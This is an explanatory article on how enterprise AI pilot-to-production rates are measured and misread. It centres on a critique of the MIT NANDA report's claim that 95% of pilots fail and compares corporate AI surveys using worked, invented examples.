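# What enterprise AI pilot-to-production data can and cannot tell forecasters

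## What is a pilot-to-production rate, and what do forecasters want from it?

A pilot-to-production rate is the share of trials of a new tool that become part of an organisation's routine work. For artificial intelligence (AI), the figure usually comes from a survey of company executives and looks low. A typical recent example is The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026), which reports on a poll of more than 3,000 executives by the consulting firm Deloitte. Managers read such figures to see how their own projects compare. Forecasters read them because stalled trials look like early evidence of how soon AI will change output, productivity and jobs across a whole economy. But the rate covers only one of several steps between a trial in one office and a change in national output.

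### From a first test to the national accounts

At a hypothetical insurer, clerks write thousands of letters a week to customers about their claims. A manager thinks a language model could draft them. An engineer gives the model two hundred old claim files and compares its drafts with the letters clerks sent. This early test of whether the tool works at all is the proof of concept, and no customer receives the drafts.

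If the drafts are good enough, the insurer runs a pilot, which is a limited trial inside the organisation before it decides whether to rely on the tool. Twenty clerks use it on live claims for three months and correct each draft before sending it. The insurer learns things it could not learn from old files, such as whether the clerks trust the drafts, how long corrections take and whether the legal department objects.

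Production means routine use in real work. The insurer connects the tool to its claims system, pays for it out of an ordinary budget and makes somebody responsible for fixing it. A tool can be in production even if only the motor claims team in one city uses it every day and every other office writes its letters by hand. Wide use is a further stage, at which most of the insurer's clerks, and later most insurers, use such a tool for most of their letters.

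The next stage is profit-and-loss impact, a change in revenue, costs or profit that the company attributes to AI. A clerk who finishes an hour early adds to the insurer's profit only if the insurer then handles more claims, pays less overtime or hires fewer people, and the gain exceeds the software bill. The last stage is national productivity statistics, in which government statisticians compare the output of all businesses with the hours and other resources that went into it. Those statistics have no separate entry for claims letters.

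Some organisations record AI projects by stage. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells federal agencies to sort their uses of AI into pre-deployment (still in development or acquisition), pilot, deployed and retired. A use counts as deployed once an agency has "actively authorized or utilized" it to support its work, which, read literally, includes an authorised tool with almost no users. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies listed about 3,600 uses for 2025. Most were in pre-deployment or pilot, and agencies had retired roughly 9%.

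The inventory shows how many uses are in each stage at one moment, so dividing one of those totals by another does not give a conversion rate. Calculating that rate requires following the same pilots until each one ends or goes into production. The federal system includes a permanent identifier for tracking each use, but FedScoop reports that some agencies do not maintain it. Changes in reporting also affect the totals. NASA's listed uses rose from 18 to 425 in a year, which its spokeswoman attributed to fuller reporting rather than a major change in actual use.

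### One chain, many rates

Anyone with counts for two stages can compute a rate between them. Suppose that a hundred insurers consider the letter-drafting tool, that each tries it at most once, and that they get as far as this:

| Stage | Insurers that reach it (invented) |
|---|---|
| Considered the tool | 100 |
| Proof of concept | 50 |
| Pilot | 30 |
| Production | 15 |
| Wide use inside the insurer | 9 |
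| Profit-and-loss impact | 3 |

The conversion rate, meaning the share of pilots that reach production, is 15 out of 30, or 50%. The share of all 100 insurers with the tool in production is 15%. Three pilots led to a change in profit, which is 10% of the pilots and 3% of the insurers. From the same data, an enthusiast could write that half of all pilots succeed and a sceptic that 97% of insurers get nothing from AI. Comparing every pair of the six stages gives fifteen rates, which range from 3% to 60%.

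Real companies run many pilots at once, which widens the gap between the share of pilots that reach production and the share of companies with AI in production. If every insurer tried ten tools and kept one, the conversion rate would be 10%, but 100% of insurers would have AI in production. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of several steps), up from 27% a year earlier. This is closer to a share of companies than a share of pilots, and nobody can work out from it how many pilots those organisations started or dropped. The Deloitte headline refers to pilots, but the poll's respondents were executives, so a reader would have to see the exact question before treating 25% as a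 conversion rate.

### What productivity measures

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity is output divided by all measured inputs combined, including labour, equipment and software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains the two with companies that dig trenches. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile a day by hand. Bob digs the same distance with two people and an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight more employees, so the two companies have the same total factor productivity. Carlos also has two people and an excavator, but digs a mile and a half a day. His total factor productivity is 50% higher than Bob's, perhaps because he schedules the work or trains his people better.

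The insurer's case works the same way. Suppose 100 clerks used to write all the letters and 80 can do it with the tool. Output per hour rises by 25%. If the software costs as much as 15 clerks, the insurer now uses the equivalent of 95 clerks instead of 100, and total factor productivity in that department rises by about 5%.

For a whole economy, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook connects the two measures in an approximate equation:

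growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in total factor productivity + (capital's share × growth in capital per hour worked) + (labour's share × growth in the skills and experience of the workforce)

The shares are the fractions of the value of output that go to capital and to labour. A country that buys a lot of computing equipment can raise its labour productivity through the middle term alone, with no gain in overall efficiency. The handbook also shows that some successful tools will hardly affect measured productivity. Statisticians estimate the output of general government largely from what it pays its workers, which implies little or no productivity growth. The Bureau therefore leaves government out of its business-sector figures, so federal agencies could put all 3,600 of their AI uses into daily service without directly raising business-sector productivity.

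Even in private business, a single tool has little effect on national productivity. If claims letters took up one in every thousand hours worked in a country, and every insurer cut that time by a fifth, the saving would be 0.02% of national hours. That saving would raise national productivity only if people used the freed hours to produce something else or worked fewer hours.

Large forecasts for AI therefore assume it is a general-purpose technology, one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. On this view, thousands of small savings add up, and new products and ways of working add further gains. The gains may take years to show, and some economists expect measured productivity to dip before it rises, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve.

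### Capability, adoption and effect

Forecasters try to predict three things about AI: what AI systems can do, how fast firms adopt them, and when output or productivity changes as a result. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same division, collecting monthly forecasts of AI "capabilities, adoption, and impact" from 339 experts.

A capability forecast concerns the systems themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, whether or not any company uses the model. An adoption forecast concerns how much people use AI. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel expected AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030. The third target is AI's economic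 effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public about measures such as growth in gross domestic product (GDP) and total factor productivity. The median respondent in every group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat above the usual official projections.

AI adoption can be widespread even when use is light and reported effects are small. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the survey, 69% of firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives reported no impact on their own firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives who used AI themselves averaged only an hour and a half a week, which may partly explain the result.

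In forecasts, too, large gains in AI capability need not bring large economic effects. The economists whom Karger and colleagues questioned gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person five days. Most of the economists still forecast economic growth close to its historical trend. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, lists slow and uneven diffusion among their reasons. Some recalled that decades passed between the spread of electrification, cars or personal computers and the gains in productivity. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less because they had different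 views of how fast AI would progress.

A conversion rate attracts forecasters because the dispute is largely about what happens between a capable system and a change in output, and the rate directly measures one step in between, the move from pilot to production. Even for adoption, the rate is only one ingredient, because it leaves out how many pilots companies start. If a tenth of 1,000 pilots succeed, 100 tools reach production, compared with 10 if half of 20 do. The rate also doesn't show how long the move takes or how widely a company uses the tool afterwards, and it misses employees who start using a chatbot on their own, without a pilot.

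The conversion rate is less closely connected to the other two targets. A pilot that stops because the drafts contain mistakes is evidence about capability, but a pilot can also stop for unrelated reasons, such as the legal department refusing to sign. The rate also does not show whether a tool in production changes the firm's profit.

### How the figures entered the argument

In August 2025 the press reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, citing a report by NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. *No one knows how the AI bubble will pop*, published by Sources, said that to many people this felt like the "first hard data point" showing that hype had outrun reality. Technology shares fell that week. In *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, Kahn (2025) wrote that investors had read the report as "an indictment of AI as a whole". Kahn himself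 thought the report mostly blamed how companies used the tools, and he noted that earlier surveys with similar results had not moved share prices. One of these, a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, found that 88% of pilots failed to reach production.

*Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the MIT figure as direct evidence that AI has small effects on productivity and profit. It also cites a Boston Consulting Group finding that only 5% of companies were seeing real returns, and calls this "the same 5% success rate", although the MIT figure refers to pilots and the other to companies. The post also quotes a survey by the data firm S&P Global, in which 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI pilots. Kahn reports this result as 42% of pilots abandoned, which is a different quantity. If every company ran the same number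 of pilots, the share of pilots abandoned could be anywhere from about 21% to about 71%.

Another post on the same forum, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, draws a conclusion about AI capability from business results. It argues that generative AI makes no profit and can do little of practical use for business customers, and counts this among the reasons to doubt that artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities, is near. The post cites no conversion rate. Its inference also skips every stage between a model's abilities and a company's accounts, and a problem at any of them could explain disappointing profits.

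Some use the same evidence to make a milder argument, that adoption will be delayed. In *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, Romero (2025) thought that the MIT researchers had looked for profits too early to learn whether the technology works, and took their result as a warning about how hard it might be to fit generative AI into existing work. A low conversion rate is more relevant to this claim about adoption than to claims about capability.

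People who expect large effects also had figures to cite. Romero recounts that ten weeks after the 95% headline, the Wharton business school reported that 75% of enterprises were already seeing a positive return on generative AI. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) described companies moving "from AI pilots to full deployments" and reported that weekly messages on the business version of ChatGPT had grown about eightfold in a year. It compared this phase to the history of general-purpose technologies from steam engines to semiconductors. OpenAI sells the product, and its records cover organisations that had already bought it, so they exclude pilots that ended without a purchase. Message counts measure usage, which comes after the stage where most pilots are supposed to fail, so the eightfold growth could be accurate even if very few pilots reached production.

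The podcast host Wiblin (2026) recalculated the MIT report's 5% success rate with a different denominator. The 5% was a share of all the organisations in the sample, he pointed out, but only 20% of them had piloted a custom AI tool, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. Wiblin called that rate "very impressive" for projects that used models from 2024 and had to show a marked gain within six months.

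## Where does the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail come from?

The claim comes from *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues, a report dated July 2025. Its four authors had ties to NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized AI), a project that began at the MIT Media Lab and develops ways for AI agents to work together across the internet. Its executive summary opens with the statement that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" from generative AI, and in August the press reported this as a failure rate for pilots. The report's data support neither version. The closest result is that 5% of organisations had successfully implemented one type of AI tool, and most of the other 95% had never piloted that type.

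### Whom the authors asked

From January to June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI initiatives that companies had made public. They do not name the organisations or the conferences. They also do not explain how they chose the initiatives or combined the three sources.

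According to the questions in the paper's appendix, interviewers asked executives how many generative AI pilots their organisation had launched since January 2024, and how many of those it had since deployed at scale. Dividing the second total by the first would give a conversion rate for the pilots in the sample, but the paper publishes neither total. Wing VC noticed this gap and complained in *The State of AI in the Enterprise* that the questions did not seem to match the published chart, which counts something else.

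### From 60% to 5%

The chart covers two types of tool. General-purpose chatbots include ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Task-specific tools are those that a company builds or buys for a particular job, like the insurer's system for drafting claims letters. For each type, the authors give the share of organisations at three stages:

| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
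|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

Subtracting the last figure from 100% gives the claimed 95% failure rate. But that 95% includes the 40% of organisations that never investigated a task-specific tool and another 40% that investigated one without starting a pilot. Among organisations that ran a pilot, the success rate is 25% (5 out of 20), as Wiblin calculated. The same calculation for chatbots gives 80% (40 out of 50).

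This arithmetic works only if all the percentages refer to the same group of organisations. Raynovich objected in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* that the chart leaves this unclear. If the 5% were a share of the organisations that had run pilots, the headline would be roughly right. But the text of *The GenAI Divide* suggests that it is a share of all organisations. The report gives chatbots a pilot-to-implementation rate of about 83%, which is close to 40 divided by 50 (rounding in the chart may explain the difference). If the 40% were already a share of the organisations with pilots, the rate would simply be 40%. The preceding paragraph gives 95% as the failure rate of "enterprise AI solutions". So the report divided by the number of pilots for chatbots, but by the number of all organisations for task-specific tools.

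The chart counts organisations, each of which may have run many pilots, so even the corrected 25% is a conversion rate for organisations rather than pilots. Without the totals from the interviews, nobody can tell how much the two rates differed in this sample.

*The GenAI Divide* also does not state how many organisations the chart covers. Its figures are described as coming from individual interviews, so the number is most likely 52. Two organisations would be 4% of 52 and three would be 6%, so the reported 5% may represent only two or three organisations.

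A confidence interval shows how little so few cases can establish. Wilson's formula, a standard choice for small samples, gives the interval as

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of successes in the sample, n is the size of the sample, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With three successes among 52 organisations, the interval runs from about 2% to 16%. About ten of the 52 ran a pilot, and three successes out of ten give an interval from 11% to 60%. If the authors instead pooled the interviews with the 153 survey responses, about ten of 41 organisations with pilots succeeded, and the interval is 14% to 39%. All of these intervals assume a random sample of organisations, which the authors did not have, so the true uncertainty is larger.

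A success rate range of 11% to 60% is too wide to be much use to a forecaster. A rate near 11% would be consistent with companies taking many years to adopt task-specific AI, while a rate near 60% would be impressive for almost any new business software.

### What counted as success

The number 5% appears in the report with several meanings. Both the thing counted and the test of success change from passage to passage:

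| Where the 5% appears | 5% of what | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary, opening sentence | Organisations | Any return at all (the other 95% get "zero return") |
| Executive summary, same paragraph | "Integrated AI pilots" | "Extracting millions in value" |
| Executive summary, next paragraph | Organisations | Reaching production |
| Chapter on pilots | Custom AI tools | Reaching production |
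| Note under the chart | Organisations, apparently | A "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, as users or executives describe it |
| List of myths about AI | Enterprises | AI tools built into workflows at scale |

The methods appendix gives one more definition, deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators. It also says that return on investment was measured six months after the pilot.

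The same tool can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the insurer's clerks use the letter-drafting tool every day and each saves ten minutes. The tool is in production and probably has some return, but an executive might not call the effect "marked", and it will certainly not yield millions. By the definition under the chart, this insurer could be among the 95%. But that definition requires no evidence from the company's accounts, so a manager who believes the tool has made the team much more productive can report a success even if profits have not moved.

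The note under the chart defines success only for task-specific tools. In the executive summary, nearly 40% of organisations "report deployment" of chatbots, which sounds like a much easier test. Part of the gap between 40% and 5% could therefore come from comparing ordinary use of chatbots with a marked effect from task-specific tools.

The report also gives two deployment rates that are hard to reconcile with the chart. The rate is about 67% when companies worked with outside vendors on customised tools that could learn, and 33% for tools that companies built themselves. Any mix of the two would give an overall rate between 33% and 67%, so it cannot be 25%, let alone 5%. Deployment here must be defined more loosely than successful implementation in the chart, unless the two rates leave out a large group of pilots that did far worse.

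A third possibility is that 67% and 33% are shares of all the tools that companies deployed, rather than success rates. The accompanying table has the heading "% of Deployments", and its two figures, 66% and 33%, add up to almost 100%. For example, companies might have built 100 tools and bought 50, then put 10 of the built tools and 20 of the bought ones into use. Bought tools would make up 67% of deployments, but only 40% of the bought tools and 10% of the built ones would have succeeded. The overall success rate would be 20%, close to the rate in the chart. This reading fits the paper's remark that attempts to build were far more common than attempts to buy, but it contradicts the paper's sentence about how often each approach worked.

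Some of the confusion probably comes from carelessness. The executive summary refers to eight major sectors, and the next chapter refers to nine. Sales and marketing receive 50% of AI budgets in one passage and about 70% a few lines later. Neither slip affects the funnel, but both make it more plausible that the meaning of 5% changed by accident.

### How the number spread

On 18 August 2025, Fortune reported in a headline that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. Estrada (2025) wrote in the story that about 5% of pilots achieve "rapid revenue acceleration", a test of success that does not appear in the MIT report that the story covered. The headline was closer to the report, which also refers to a 95% failure rate and to 5% of pilots.

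Estrada described the research as 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees. The report's figures are 52 organisations and 153 leaders, which Lichtenberg (2025) gave correctly the next day in the same magazine, in *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming*. Two days after that, Kahn repeated Estrada's figures, along with Estrada's claim that tools built in-house succeeded "only one-third as often" as bought ones. In the report, in-house tools succeeded a third of the time, which is half as often as bought ones.

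Readers who wanted to check the claim had trouble finding the report. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, recounts in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* (2025) that he submitted his details through a form on NANDA's website, received nothing, and eventually found a copy attached to a LinkedIn post.

Meanwhile, the claim broadened. Sanders, in *Why to be Skeptical of the MIT Report Headlines*, collected examples from the first week. Forbes ran the headline "MIT Says 95% Of Enterprise AI Fails", which dropped both "generative" and "pilots". Axios reported that 95% of companies got zero returns. A month later, Reese (2025), in *The shadow AI economy isn’t rebellion, it’s an $8.1 billion signal*, wrote that 95% of corporate AI initiatives fail to reach production.

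The claim's effect on the stock market is less certain than its later reputation suggests. On 19 August the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, fell 1.4%, and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 3.5%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Led Tech Slide Cracks Summer Calm in Stocks* (2025). The software company Palantir lost nearly 10%, but more than 350 of the companies in the broader S&P 500 rose that day. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, attributed part of the fall to the report behind the claim, and thought that remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, might have made it worse. A few days earlier, Altman had compared the enthusiasm for AI with the dotcom bubble.

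Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, who heads equities at UBS Global Wealth Management, called the report one possible contributor to the fall. But Value the Markets' *Wall Street steadies as Nvidia, Palantir and other AI stars* suggests that high share prices may have been the larger factor. Nvidia's shares had already risen 35.5% that year and Palantir's had more than doubled. Because there are several explanations for one or two days of trading, we can't tell how much of the fall the 95% figure caused. Even if it caused the whole fall, that would only show what investors believed about AI, not how pilots were going.

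The claim kept circulating even though corrections began in the first week, when VentureBeat called the statistic "deeply misunderstood". In October 2025, Wing VC asked executives what share of their AI pilots they expected to reach production. The median expectation was 50%, and one executive answered "higher than [the] MIT study". *An MIT study found 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots delivered* (James, 2026) repeated the claim in July 2026, and *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time* (Blake, 2026) repeated it that November, sixteen months after the date on the MIT report.

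The figure got much of its authority from MIT's name. When the technology analyst Azeem Azhar asked the university about the report, Tod Machover, faculty director of the MIT Media Lab, called it "a preliminary, non-peer-reviewed piece" and said individual researchers had posted it briefly to get feedback. In December 2025 Kimberly Allen, MIT's head of media relations, confirmed that MIT investigators had taken part in the work and said it was unpublished. The report itself calls its findings preliminary on its second page. It names only one reviewer, Pradyumna Chari, who is also listed on the cover as one of its four authors.

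### The critics

Werbach read the report several times and could not find the source of its statement that 95% of organisations get zero return. The closest figure was the 5% in the chart, but that covers only custom tools, and a tool without a "marked and sustained" effect can still produce some return. The interviewers had asked executives whether they had seen a measurable return from any generative AI. If 95% had answered no, Werbach argued, the report would surely have included that result. He called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report. He added that a failure to prove that most projects fail is not evidence that they succeed.

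Azhar and his co-author Petrovic criticised the statistics in *The GenAI Divide*, which gives no confidence interval for the 95%, although its appendix mentions calculating intervals "where applicable". They worked one out by resampling a group of 52 organisations with 49 failures, and got a failure rate between 86.5% and 100%. They also pointed out that companies' use of AI was growing fast during the six months of interviews, so an executive who said no in January might have said yes in June. They guessed that about 85% of organisations with pilots had no clear result yet, and one in seven did. The one-in-seven figure depends on their judgement of the sample's biases and is lower than the 25% success rate in the chart.

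Raynovich offered a different kind of rebuttal, a database of more than 130 companies that had publicly reported gains from AI. He acknowledged that it over-represents successes. A list of successes cannot show that the failure rate is below 95% unless we also know how many companies tried AI.

Wiblin's correction is the best known, but it goes too far in places. He concludes that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit", but the chart counts organisations, and its definition of success includes productivity gains without any profit. The written summary of his episode also puts regular use of tools like ChatGPT at over 90% of staff, while the figure in the report's text is the share of companies whose workers use them regularly. The mistake may come from a chart in the report that labels the 90% as employees.

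Several critics also questioned the authors' motives. According to Wiblin, two of the four authors are MIT researchers who now work on frameworks for AI agents, a third is a product manager for agents at Microsoft, and the fourth is founding a company that sells them. The report attributes stalled pilots mainly to tools that cannot learn or remember, and recommends agents as the remedy. It names NANDA's technology as part of the infrastructure agents will need, and warns buyers that the window for choosing such systems is "rapidly closing". The acknowledgements explain what NANDA builds, but the authors do not declare an interest.

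Kahn had raised the same possibility in the first week and saw no sign that NANDA had skewed its results. Werbach and Wiblin both assume that the report was written in good faith. The conflict of interest is a good reason to be sceptical of the report's diagnosis and recommended solution. It matters less for the finding that 20% of organisations had piloted a task-specific tool, since whether a pilot took place is fairly easy to establish. The 5% figure is more open to bias, because somebody had to decide which effects were marked and sustained.

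### What the authors admit, and what survives

Challapally and colleagues acknowledge many of these weaknesses in the report's notes. They call the figures in the chart "directionally accurate" and warn that sample sizes vary and that organisations may define success differently. They say the sample may not represent all types of company or all regions, and that organisations willing to discuss their AI projects may be more experimental or more cautious than those that refused. In comparing bought and built tools, they caution that companies that choose to work with vendors may simply be better at such projects.

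*The GenAI Divide* also acknowledges that six months may be too short to judge complex systems, and that its success rates may be too low as a result. It found that large companies took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation, so many of their projects could not have finished in time to count. The 95% figure appears on page 3 without any qualification, and the caveat about timing is on page 24.

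The finding that far more organisations in the sample had piloted chatbots than task-specific tools, 50% against 20%, holds up reasonably well. If the percentages are based on 52 organisations, the 95% intervals are about 37% to 63% for chatbots and 11% to 32% for task-specific tools, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Most of these organisations had not yet tried task-specific tools in the first half of 2025, so they should not be counted as having failed with them.

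The other finding is that employees used AI without waiting for a pilot. Workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, though only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription to a chatbot or similar tool. People who attend industry conferences and agree to interviews about AI probably work at companies where such use is more common than average. A single employee may also be enough to put a company in the 90%, so the figure is weak evidence of how much work was done with AI. It does show that staff could use AI every day at a company with no successful pilot, or no pilot at all.

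## Why do surveys of companies using AI give such different numbers?

Most other surveys of companies have far more respondents than NANDA had, and several publish their exact questions. Their results still differ widely, even within a single survey. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 80% of respondents who use AI in their jobs thought it had improved their own productivity, but only about 6% attributed a substantial share of their organisation's profit to it. These results are compatible because the first concerns individual productivity and the second concerns company profit. Much of the disagreement between surveys similarly comes from differences in what they count, the denominator they use, how they define success and the period they cover.

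### The main surveys

McKinsey's survey had 1,719 respondents from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers only organisations that already had at least one AI system in daily use. In *Accountable Acceleration*, a study for the Wharton business school and the consultancy GBK Collective, Korst and Puntoni (2025) surveyed senior decision-makers at large American firms. Bain's *Executive Survey* is the smallest of the group, with 197 responses.

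Two research firms have asked more directly about projects. In *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), S&P Global asked how many proofs of concept companies abandon. Gartner (2024) measured how many AI projects of all kinds reach production. Gartner (2026) asked about AI in infrastructure and operations, the departments that keep a company's computer systems running.

| Sponsor | Date of survey | Sample | Unit counted | Denominator | What counts | Result |
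|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey (Tinkoff and colleagues) | May–June 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels | Organisation | Organisations that use AI | Scaling AI across the enterprise | 44% |
| McKinsey | As above | As above | Respondent | Respondents | AI added something to EBIT (profit before interest and tax) | 37% |
| McKinsey | As above | As above | Respondent | Respondents whose organisations use AI | At least 5% of EBIT comes from AI, and its value is "significant" | 6% |
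| McKinsey | As above | As above | Person | Respondents who use AI in their own job | AI improves own productivity | 80% |
| Deloitte | August–September 2025 | 3,235 leaders, director level and above, in 24 countries | Organisation | Organisations with AI in daily use | At least 40% of AI experiments in production | 25% |
| Wharton and GBK (Korst and Puntoni) | June–July 2025 | 801 decision-makers at US firms with 1,000 or more staff | Organisation | All respondents | Positive return on generative AI, in the respondent's view | 74% |
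| Bain | Third quarter of 2025 | 197 companies | Pilot | Pilots in software development | Moving to production at scale | 40% |
| Bain | As above | As above | Company | All respondents | More revenue or lower costs from generative AI | 23% |
| S&P Global | October–November 2024 | 1,006 professionals in North America and Europe | Company | Companies with AI in production or proof of concept | Failure: company abandons most AI projects before production | 42% |
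| S&P Global | As above | As above | Project, averaged by company | Proofs of concept | Failure: abandoned before production | 46% |
| Gartner | Fourth quarter of 2023 | 644 people in the US, Germany and Britain | Project, on average | AI projects | Reaches production | 48% |
| Gartner | November–December 2025 | 782 infrastructure and operations leaders | Use case | AI use cases in those departments | Fully succeeds and meets expected return | 28% |

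### Ten invented companies

Survey results can differ widely even when nobody disagrees about the facts. In a small example, ten companies have run 100 pilots between them. Sixteen are now in production, 59 have been abandoned, and 25 are still running.

| Company | Pilots | In production | Share in production | Abandoned | Spent on all pilots ($m) | Spent on pilots now in production ($m) | Did AI raise profit? |
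|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4 | 10% | 30 | 22 | 12 | Yes |
| B | 20 | 2 | 10% | 12 | 9 | 4 | No |
| C | 10 | 3 | 30% | 4 | 5 | 2 | No |
| D | 10 | 1 | 10% | 6 | 3 | 1 | No |
| E | 5 | 2 | 40% | 1 | 3 | 2 | No |
| F | 5 | 0 | 0% | 3 | 2 | 0 | No |
| G | 4 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| H | 3 | 0 | 0% | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| I | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 2 | 1 | No |
| J | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
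| All | 100 | 16 | 16% | 59 | 50 | 24 | 2 of 10 |

Each of these is a correct calculation from the table:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pilots that reached production | 16% |
| Pilots that reached production, leaving out those still running | 21% |
| Average of the ten companies' conversion rates | 30% |
| Companies with at least 40% of their pilots in production (Deloitte's measure) | 40% |
| Pilot spending that went to tools now in production | 48% |
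| Companies that abandoned most of their pilots (S&P Global's measure) | 50% |
| Companies with at least one tool in production | 80% |
| Companies where AI raised profit | 20% |

Much of the spread comes from Company A. It ran 40% of the pilots, so its low conversion rate pulls down the first result. The average across companies gives it the same weight as Company J, whose only pilot succeeded. The result rises again when pilots are weighted by spending, because Company A stopped its failing pilots early and spent more than half its budget on four tools that worked.

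Company A is also one of the two companies whose profit rose, despite its 10% conversion rate. A low conversion rate doesn't necessarily mean that a company has used AI badly, because a company that tries many cheap ideas and keeps the best few may do better than one that tries a single safe idea. None of the results in the survey table weights projects by cost, though a cost-weighted rate might be the most useful measure for an investor.

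### Units and denominators

Gartner's survey of infrastructure leaders reported results both by use case and by leader. Only 28% of use cases fully succeeded, but 77% of leaders had at least one success. 20% of use cases failed outright, but 57% of leaders had at least one failure. At least a third of the leaders must therefore have had both a success and a failure.

These figures fit together better than they seem to. If each use case succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a leader with n use cases has at least one success with probability

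1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each leader has four use cases, and each use case has a 28% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure, the formula gives a 73% chance of at least one success and a 59% chance of at least one failure. Both figures are close to what Gartner found. The more projects a company runs, the more likely it is to have at least one success.

The same effect appears in McKinsey's results for AI agents. In any given business function, at most 12% of respondents reported scaling agents. But even at smaller organisations, 22% of respondents reported scaling them in at least one function.

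Deloitte's result is harder to turn into an average conversion rate, because it gives only the share of companies at or above a threshold. Deloitte asked leaders to estimate what percentage of their AI experiments, such as pilots and test cases, had moved into production, and a quarter answered 40% or more. The average across companies could therefore be anywhere from 10% to almost 55%. If the top quarter had each moved exactly 40% into production and the other companies none, the average would be 0.25 × 40% = 10%. If the top quarter had moved everything and the rest just under 40%, it would be almost 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 40% = 55%. The pooled rate for all experiments could fall outside that range, because some companies run many more experiments than others.

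A percentage can change with its denominator even when the unit stays the same. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 44% are scaling AI across the enterprise, but this is 44% of organisations that use AI. Those make up 89% of the total, so the share of all organisations is about 39%. They also describe high performers as about 6% of all respondents, but the 92 high performers are 6% of the 1,521 respondents at organisations using AI and 5% of the full 1,719. Tinkoff's commentary says 37% "of organizations" report an effect on EBIT, but the survey result is 37% of respondents. The two are equal only if every organisation had the same number of people in the sample.

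In Korst and Puntoni's survey, 74% of all respondents reported a positive return, and 12% thought it was too early to judge. Excluding that 12%, the share reporting a positive return was about 86%.

Bain gives enough detail to follow the denominator down several steps. Of the companies surveyed, 59% were meaningfully adopting generative AI, and it met or exceeded expectations in about 80% of cases. About 62% of the satisfied respondents also cited better business results or a successful transformation, and 78% of that group had measurable gains in revenue or cuts in costs:

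0.59 × 0.80 × 0.62 × 0.78 ≈ 0.23

About 39% of the companies that had meaningfully adopted generative AI had a measurable gain. The multiplication also mixes units, because the 80% is a share of AI use cases, while the other percentages are shares of companies or their executives.

### Tests of success

Much of the remaining variation comes from how hard it is to qualify as a success. Sorted from the easiest test to the hardest, the results from different surveys fall in nearly the order one would expect:

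| Test | Result | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves the respondent's own productivity | 80% | McKinsey |
| Positive return, in the respondent's view | 74% | Wharton and GBK |
| Better efficiency and productivity in the organisation | 66% | Deloitte |
| Lower costs | 40% | Deloitte |
| Any positive effect on EBIT | 37% | McKinsey |
| Measurable gain in revenue or cut in costs | 23% | Bain |
| At least 5% of EBIT, and "significant" value | 6% | McKinsey |

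The samples differ, so the match is rough. But it suggests these surveys describe much the same situation, in which many people find AI useful, fewer companies can identify savings, and very few get much of their profit from it.

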